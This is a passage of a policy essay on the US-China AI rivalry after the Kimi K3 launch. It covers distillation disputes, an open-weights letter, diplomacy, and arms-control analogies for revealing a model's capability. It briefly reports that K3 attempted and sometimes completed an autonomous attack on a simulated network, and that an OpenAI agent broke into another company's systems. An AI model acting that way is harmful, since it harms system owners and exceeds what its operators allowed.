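American officials soon offered another explanation for K3's strength, saying Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of American models. They had said much the same about R1. In January 2025 Sacks claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and OpenAI said it had found signs of this too.

This time officials threatened penalties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that covert, large-scale distillation could lead to sanctions. "[O]pen source is not open season on American IP," he said in a statement carried on the news page of LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange. DW reported that Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models.

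Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations makes the best public case for the accusation in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026). He points out that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and that its language closely resembles that of Claude Fable. These are signs of distillation but not proof, because the internet is full of text that Claude has written, and a model trained on enough of it could pick up the name and some of the style without anyone at Moonshot having queried Claude.

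Elie Bakouch, a researcher at the American start-up Prime Intellect, pointed out that K3 launched only 15 days after the end of a US ban that had taken Claude Fable 5 off the market. He thought that even if Moonshot had distilled the model in that time, this could not technically account for K3's performance. But Fable 5 had also been available before the ban, so Moonshot could have collected outputs then, or used older Claude models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also thought that distillation could not explain K3 away, although OpenAI was among the companies complaining about distillation.

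China's Ministry of Commerce denied the American accusations. It said the Americans had no evidence and accused them of "hegemonic behavior" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The ministry argued that Chinese models appeared too soon after the American ones to be copies, and that some Chinese models already led the world. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET notes the tension between denying the practice and calling it common in both countries.

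The ministry was right about at least one American company. Fortune (2026) reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 agent on the same Kimi model. Moonshot had published those weights for anyone to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs. The American companies' use of Kimi differs legally from Chinese companies' copying of American models, but in both cases a company used a rival's model to improve its own.

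If Moonshot needed Claude's outputs to build K3, as it is accused of doing, Americans have a little less reason to worry. K3 would then make Moonshot look more capable than it is on its own, and Moonshot would have trouble overtaking the models it copies. McGuire similarly argues that China is becoming more dependent on American technology, and the White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire still wants Washington to cut Chinese companies off from American computing power, because he fears that American laboratories cannot justify spending billions on models that others copy for free. Chan's view is less reassuring for Americans, because he credits Chinese laboratories with a great deal of talent and resources of their own. If he is right, stopping distillation would slow Moonshot down but not solve the problem that worries Washington.

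### The open letter

On 24 July, eight days after K3's launch, American technology companies published a letter defending open models. McGuire's interviewer, Michael Froman, counts 25 signatories around the time of the launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The copy hosted by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250.

The signatories argue that open models let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training their own, keep customers from depending on a single supplier, and help defenders find and fix security flaws. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They ask the government to give researchers more computing power, to avoid "premature restrictions", and to treat ordinary distillation differently from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

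The letter does not mention China or argue that open models help rivals judge each other's strength, although that argument would have been natural while Washington was worrying about K3. The companies that knew most about open models defended them on other grounds, which suggests that the industry gives reassurance little weight.

Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power to their users. The delivery company DoorDash, which also signed, already used a Kimi model for some of its simpler work. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign, though Amodei wrote afterwards that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. OpenAI signed even though most of its business also depends on closed models.

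McGuire says that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights in general, and that officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which are open. If so, the companies were partly arguing against a general ban that nobody had proposed, though a ban on Chinese models would still have hurt the companies that use them. The Chinese ministry noticed this disagreement and cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models. When a rival releases an open model that companies in the leading country find useful, it creates a domestic lobby against punishing the rival, and does so more effectively than a closed model would.

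### The joint test and its uses

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of K3's cybersecurity skills on 23 July, a week after the launch. They found K3 well below the best American models, and the details were more reassuring than the overall score. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it 20 times on average.

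But UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3 completed an entire attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. K3 was far less reliable than the best closed models, which had succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. Still, the public was about to get a free model that could sometimes take over a small, badly defended network on its own. The simulation had no defenders or alarms, so real attacks would be harder than the test suggests. These results gave planners reason to worry somewhat less about the Chinese government, but not about criminals.

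On 17 July, Sacks said K3 showed how to lose the race. Six days later, on the day of the joint test, he called for the panic to stop. This is the clearest case of an American official growing calmer about a Chinese open model, but his policy did not change. He had already opposed new regulation when he was alarmed, and calming down gave him no reason to favour it.

McGuire also used the test to play down Moonshot's claims. He said it showed that K3 was probably about six months behind American models in cybersecurity, although the two institutes had not given a figure in months. He then estimated that China was six to eight months behind overall and called for stricter controls. In 2025, Amodei had also combined a moderate estimate of the gap with a proposal to widen it.

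Despite the correction, the administration was reportedly still considering a ban on Chinese models a week after the test. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* argued that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage, leave the models available everywhere else, and undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. American researchers and companies were still testing Moonshot's next model in the autumn, so no general ban seems to have been in force by then.

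UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before Moonshot published the weights, so open release does not deserve full credit for the reassuring evidence. A sample of cybersecurity tasks was enough to show that K3 was behind the best American models in that field.

### The Trump-Xi meetings

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Moonshot launched K3 two months later, so it cannot have caused that agreement. American testers already had DeepSeek V4, which CAISI placed eight months behind the frontier, so the US government knew that China was fairly close. The Chinese government had just learned about Mythos, a closed model. Fear of what such a model could do to both countries' networks explains the timing at least as well as any open release.

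K3 then made the talks harder to hold. Xiao describes how the shock in Silicon Valley led to the distillation dispute, Bessent's talk of sanctions and the ministry's complaint of double standards. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba stopped its staff from using the model. Xiao, who wants the dialogue to succeed, worried in early September that such moves could become a cycle of escalation, which is close to the spiral Jervis describes.

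After a three-day summit in Washington in late September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs.

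The announcements on AI did not cover open models. Loke and Casper had proposed a US-Chinese working group on that subject in June, but the published terms include nothing like it. The incident channel is much closer to what Xiao had suggested three weeks before the summit: emergency contact points between agencies that could later develop into something more formal.

The next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, came closer to the question of how rivals learn about each other's models, though neither of the ideas Bessent described depends on anyone publishing weights. He said beforehand that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should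 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

Competition continued alongside the talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said at the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination on safety. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts told CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that new American limits on AI chips were already straining the truce.

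Near-parity may still have helped bring the two governments to talks. Governments rarely set up a hotline with a country they consider far behind, and Berkowitz reads the September agreement as an admission that each side is a serious competitor. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, too, a state that has caught up may accept a pause it would have refused when it was further behind. But R1 showed that China was close, and no official talks followed for well over a year. By 2026 the governments had other reasons to talk, which would have existed even if every Chinese model had been closed. An OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems in July, and prominent Americans had been demanding stricter regulation in the weeks before the September summit.

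### Chip controls, politics and lobbying

Chip export policy is a poor measure of how much any particular release alarmed the US government. The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022, when Chinese open models attracted little attention. It has since tightened and loosened the limits for reasons that include trade. It changed course on the H20 chip within three months in 2025, and imposed new limits around the time of a friendly summit in 2026.

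The controls also affect what people infer from a release. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said in 2026 that the company could not simply use more computing power and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. Testing K3 cannot settle whether the controls failed. People who think they did can cite K3 as evidence that China found a way around them, while McGuire cites it to argue that China still needs American chips and that enforcement should be stricter.

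Companies used the releases to ask for things they already wanted. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", then asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American laboratories were "clearly worried" about K3 and would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open models. Mozilla promotes open-source software and signed the July letter, so his interpretation also serves its interests.

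The evidence that the two releases reassured people is mainly in what they said. Lutnick, Sacks and McGuire all took comfort from tests, but no American laboratory or agency is known to have slowed down or lifted a restriction because a Chinese open model proved weaker than feared. Alarm had more visible effects, including bans from government devices, threats of sanctions and some of the pressure to restrict the H20 chip. The evidence of imitation is stronger still, because companies such as Cursor and Thinking Machines openly used Kimi models. This record probably understates reassurance, because companies rarely announce a decision not to hurry.

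The timing of K3 helps separate the effect of seeing a rival's capability from the effect of receiving its weights. The shock, Sacks's warning, the joint test and the open letter all came in the eleven days before Moonshot published the weights, when K3 was in practice a closed model. People knew the weights were coming, and some were reacting to that prospect. But K3 would probably have caused much of the same alarm if Moonshot had never released the weights, because any paying customer could see most of what surprised Americans.

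## Other ways to show capability without giving the model away

The launch of Kimi K3 showed that a developer can reveal a good deal about a model without releasing its weights. How well this works depends on whether rivals believe what they see and what else they learn while checking. Governments have long had the same problem when showing rivals what their weapons can do.

### Inspections that reveal too much

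Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep arming when an agreement to limit arms would leave both sides better off. Their explanation is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Without this problem, a state could dispel fears of secret cheating by opening its bases. An agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or outbuild the other side.

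Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, their condition for deterring secret cheating is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the other side can offer for compliance, *G* is how much better off a newly armed state is than one caught cheating, and *k* is the cost of the programme. If λ is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1, an agreement requires τ to be at least 0.375. Inspectors who would catch two fifths of such programmes would therefore be enough, while spies who would catch only a fifth would not. But if inspections that thorough also showed the other side where to bomb, there would be no agreement.

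Iraq shows how inspections can go wrong. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The world was never reassured, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count from outside.

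Coe and Vaynman say the trade-off is worst when other secrets are "colocated" with whatever the inspectors came to see. With a downloaded model, the secret and the evidence are the same file. If the model stays on the developer's servers, a rival can test it without getting the file, though this protection is imperfect because the rival can train on the model's answers.

Inspectors inside a laboratory would also see its chips and perhaps its next model. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control across modern weapons technologies, finds a similar problem with "highly integrated" technologies, where proving compliance may expose other capabilities. A company such as Moonshot, which already publishes its weights and long technical reports, has less to lose from inspectors than a company that sells only closed models.

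### When states reveal secret weapons

Some military capabilities work only while they are secret. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of American methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States could not use these methods to deter the Soviets without revealing them, which would have prompted the Soviets to make their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost.

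In their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if the rival would struggle to respond. In 1983 the United States published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about the airliner it had shot down. The United States had other interception methods available, and the Soviet air defence forces were too inflexible to change their communications quickly.

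By this test, a leading developer should usually reveal its scores but not its weights. Its capabilities are rarely unique for long, and a rival that sees only a high score still needs months of work to match it, whereas a rival with the weights can match it as soon as the download finishes. The exception is an ability that depends on secret flaws in someone else's software, because even a vague announcement may prompt the owner to look for them.

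States can also reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft were real while apparently feeding them false technical details. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, also recommends showing that a missile can hit a ship at a given range but withholding the data on how it does so. Anthropic did something like this when it announced Mythos.

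Holmes also warns that appearances can mislead. Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennae on deck and looked formidable, while American ships carried better missiles inside their hulls. A model tuned to public benchmarks can likewise look more capable than it is.

Accurate information can also do harm. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord examined seven international crises between 1812 and 1969 in which neither side wanted war. Four ended in war, according to *Too Much Information*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of their 1999 article. They argue that open politics produces a lot of noise, and that belligerent statements attract more attention than conciliatory ones. The reaction to K3 fits this description, since the loudest early comments came from people who already wanted a change of policy.

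The seven crises cannot show how many others openness prevented, because a prevented crisis would not be on the list. They also involve openness about a country's whole political debate, which is much broader than openness about a test result. Lord's later book is closer to the AI case. According to *The Limits of Transparency* (Aftergood, 2006), she argues that information about military capabilities can expose a weak state and encourage a strong one to attack it. A follower in AI might therefore have good reason not to let a hostile leader measure its capabilities precisely.

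### One model, four methods

Suppose a firm has finished a model six months ahead of its closest rival's best. The rival correctly estimates the gap at six months, but with a standard deviation of six months. If it plans for all but the worst 5% of cases, it prepares for a gap of 6 + (1.645 × 6), or about 16 months. The firm wants to lower that figure without losing its lead.

A firm could publish its model's test scores. A rival would then learn which tasks the model can do and which tests to aim for, but would have to trust the firm's choice of tests and its account of how it ran them. DeepSeek's own scores for V4 were much more favorable than CAISI's, so the rival should remain fairly doubtful.

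A government institute or neutral body could test the model with private questions and publish a summary. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing of high-risk models before release, as Loke and Casper note in The Wire China. The rival can copy nothing from a summary, but it has to trust the institute instead of the firm. An American competitor might believe CAISI's report on an American model, but Beijing has less reason to, especially after Lutnick used a CAISI result to announce American dominance.

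The third method is a joint test, in which institutes from both countries agree on the questions and the set-up and watch the same runs on the firm's servers. Such a test could follow the example of the Open Skies Treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the treaty's members may fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country below may inspect the aircraft first. Agreed questions would similarly limit how much each side sees. The rival would still have to trust that the firm was running its real model and not a weaker one.

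Finally, the firm could publish the weights after a delay. The rival can then test the old model however it likes, but must guess what the firm has done since.

The table also includes immediate release for comparison. The last column depends on invented standard deviations: 4 months for published scores, 3 for a trusted institute, 2.5 for a joint test, 2 for an immediate download, and 3.6 for a download delayed by six months.

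| Method | What the rival can copy | Whom it must trust | Gap it prepares for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | A target to aim for | The firm | 12.6 months |
| Government or neutral test | Little or nothing | The tester | 10.9 months |
| Joint test | Some outputs and testing methods | The firm, to bring its real model | 10.1 months |
| Release after six months | The old model | Nobody about the old model, the firm about newer ones | 11.9 months |
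| Immediate release | The new model | Nobody about the released model | 9.3 months |

In this example, a joint test provides most of the reassurance of immediate release and gives away far less. But if the rival distrusts the institute, the second method reassures it no more than published scores would.

A longer delay saves the rival less work but leaves it with older information about the firm. If both firms advance at the same pace, the rival would match the new model by itself after six months, so a copy released after *d* months saves it 6 − *d* months of work. The figures below start from a variance of 4 after testing and add 1.5 for each month of delay.

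| Delay | Work a copy saves the rival | Gap it prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 9.3 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 10.8 months |
| 6 months | None | 11.9 months |

Even with the longest delay, a competitor that started a year behind would save six months, so the firm could keep its lead over its closest rival but gain several new rivals.

Delayed release also works well with published scores. If a firm announces results at launch and publishes the weights six months later, anyone can then rerun the tests and check whether it told the truth. A firm that passes this check several times gives its rivals a reason to believe the scores it reports for its newest model, which they cannot yet download.

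### The risks of sharing tests

Bucknall and colleagues list four ways cooperation on AI safety could hurt a country. It could make all AI more capable, help a rival more than the country itself, expose other secrets, or give a rival the chance to do damage. They find research on verification and shared safety procedures easier for rivals than joint work on infrastructure or evaluations, though they do not advise against such joint work.

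Testing methods can also help improve a model. Testers found that models solved many problems better when told to think step by step, and developers then built that instruction into some of their products. A test for a dangerous skill also lets anyone trying to develop that skill track their progress. Cybersecurity tests may draw on knowledge of a country's own weak points, and joint testers may need privileged access to a model or the systems around it, which a hostile partner could exploit.

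Test results alone can help a competitor. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that a leaked result may point a rival towards a line of research it had not thought promising. Companies that expect leaks may also stop cooperating with the institutes that test their models. Thurnherr would let the British and American institutes share testing standards freely with other countries' institutes, decide case by case whether to share results from after a model's launch, and by default withhold results from before it.

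Her proposal concerns a network of mostly friendly institutes, and sharing with a rival would be riskier. Under her proposal, our firm's rival would also learn nothing about the new model until launch, when it could buy access anyway. The exchange of good testing practice that Bessent expected from the Shenzhen summit is the safer kind of cooperation, but neither government would learn from it how strong the other's models are. It could still make later joint tests possible. American and Soviet scientists worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify nuclear tests, and Bucknall and colleagues credit that work with helping to advance arms control agreements.

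### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that laboratories disclose a single number, perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity since GPT-3.5 and suggested it as a shared measure for limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gave the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These correspond to 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their average, 2 bits, is the loss, and the perplexity is 2², or 4. This is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

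On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned the idea into a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

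Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic responded within weeks by publishing its own curve. The first disclosure had encouraged the second, and the two competitors had shown each other something about their progress without releasing a model.

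Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. It misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Developers can easily game it by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

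oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) has a table of Kaplan's examples, which show how badly loss can rank models. The index is Anthropic's own measure of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rival that saw only the losses would have thought GPT-4.5 was the strongest of the four, although it was 12 points behind o3. Loss values from different companies also can't be compared, because each company calculates them with its own code. Competitors can compare how fast the loss curves fall, but they can't tell from them who is ahead.

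Anyone can calculate the perplexity of open models on the same text, so outsiders can check part of Kaplan's argument on those models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open reasoning models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, about half as fast as the best open models overall (the 95% range is 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that closed models do, especially if a cap left developers no other way to improve.

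In Coe and Vaynman's terms, perplexity does well on security, because a single number reveals very little else about the model, but poorly on transparency. An outside evaluator could calculate it on private text, but would need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and companies seldom offer that version to customers. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

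Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures that rivals could not get from a released model, covering how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access like that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could see unreleased models and report on them without taking the weights away, though a foreign rival would still have to decide whether to believe them.

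### Sharing in return for restraint

All these methods treat copying as a drawback. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that a leader can share technology in exchange for a rival's restraint. In their model, two states do research that sometimes causes accidents harmful to both, and whichever first reaches "transformative AI" gains a lasting advantage. The follower may agree to stop its research if the leader passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them then stays the same, and either side can return to racing if the other breaks the agreement.

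When ordinary advances are fairly valuable and the final prize is large, the agreement works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a state has a 40% chance of a discovery in each research period, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the decisive one, and losing the race does four times as much harm as winning does good. A follower one discovery behind would rather race because it might win, and a leader three or more ahead would rather keep everything because it expects to win anyway, so both accept the agreement only when the gap is exactly two. If losing does only as much harm as winning does good, no gap works, because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

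Payments often cannot replace sharing the technology. A follower that takes payments and stops its research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay. A follower that foresees this may refuse the money. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

Stafford and Trager compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. The comparison is disputed. Some studies find that civilian assistance makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

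They suggest that a leader could hand over all its research "up to a certain date", which resembles the delayed release in the worked example. In one version of the model, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries and expects a transfer at regular intervals. The agreement can still hold, but if the leader has no new discovery to share when a transfer is due, the follower cannot tell bad luck from cheating. Developers that publish old models on a schedule would face the same suspicion whenever they missed a date.

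But open release is a poor way to make this bargain. The leader cannot give weights only to followers that hold back, because anyone can download them. It can threaten to keep its next model closed, but that matters little to a follower with another source of open models. Most current releases also come from followers, but the bargain requires the leader to release its models. A private transfer between two governments would suit the bargain better, though each would have to check that the other had stopped.

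### Where open release still does better

Open release has the clearest advantage when the two sides share no tester they trust. CAISI could measure GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai for permission, agreeing on test questions with Beijing or relying on either's claims. Joint tests need a working relationship, which governments tend to suspend during a crisis, when reassurance would be most useful. But a rival can keep testing weights it has already downloaded.

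Open release also suits a developer that is behind. If our firm were six months behind its rival instead of ahead, the rival could measure the released model but would gain little by copying it. Smaller competitors could also copy the model, but that would matter less to a leader worried mainly about this one firm.

Having the weights is also better for finding out the most a hostile user could do with a model, because a tester can modify the weights. An institute could do this on the developer's servers, but only with the developer's permission, and few developers would let a foreign government do it.

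For a firm that is ahead, open release is usually the wrong choice while the model is new. A rival can learn most of what it needs to know about the model from private tests, if it trusts the testers. If no such testers exist, the firm can publish the model's scores now and release the weights once its closest rival has matched those scores.
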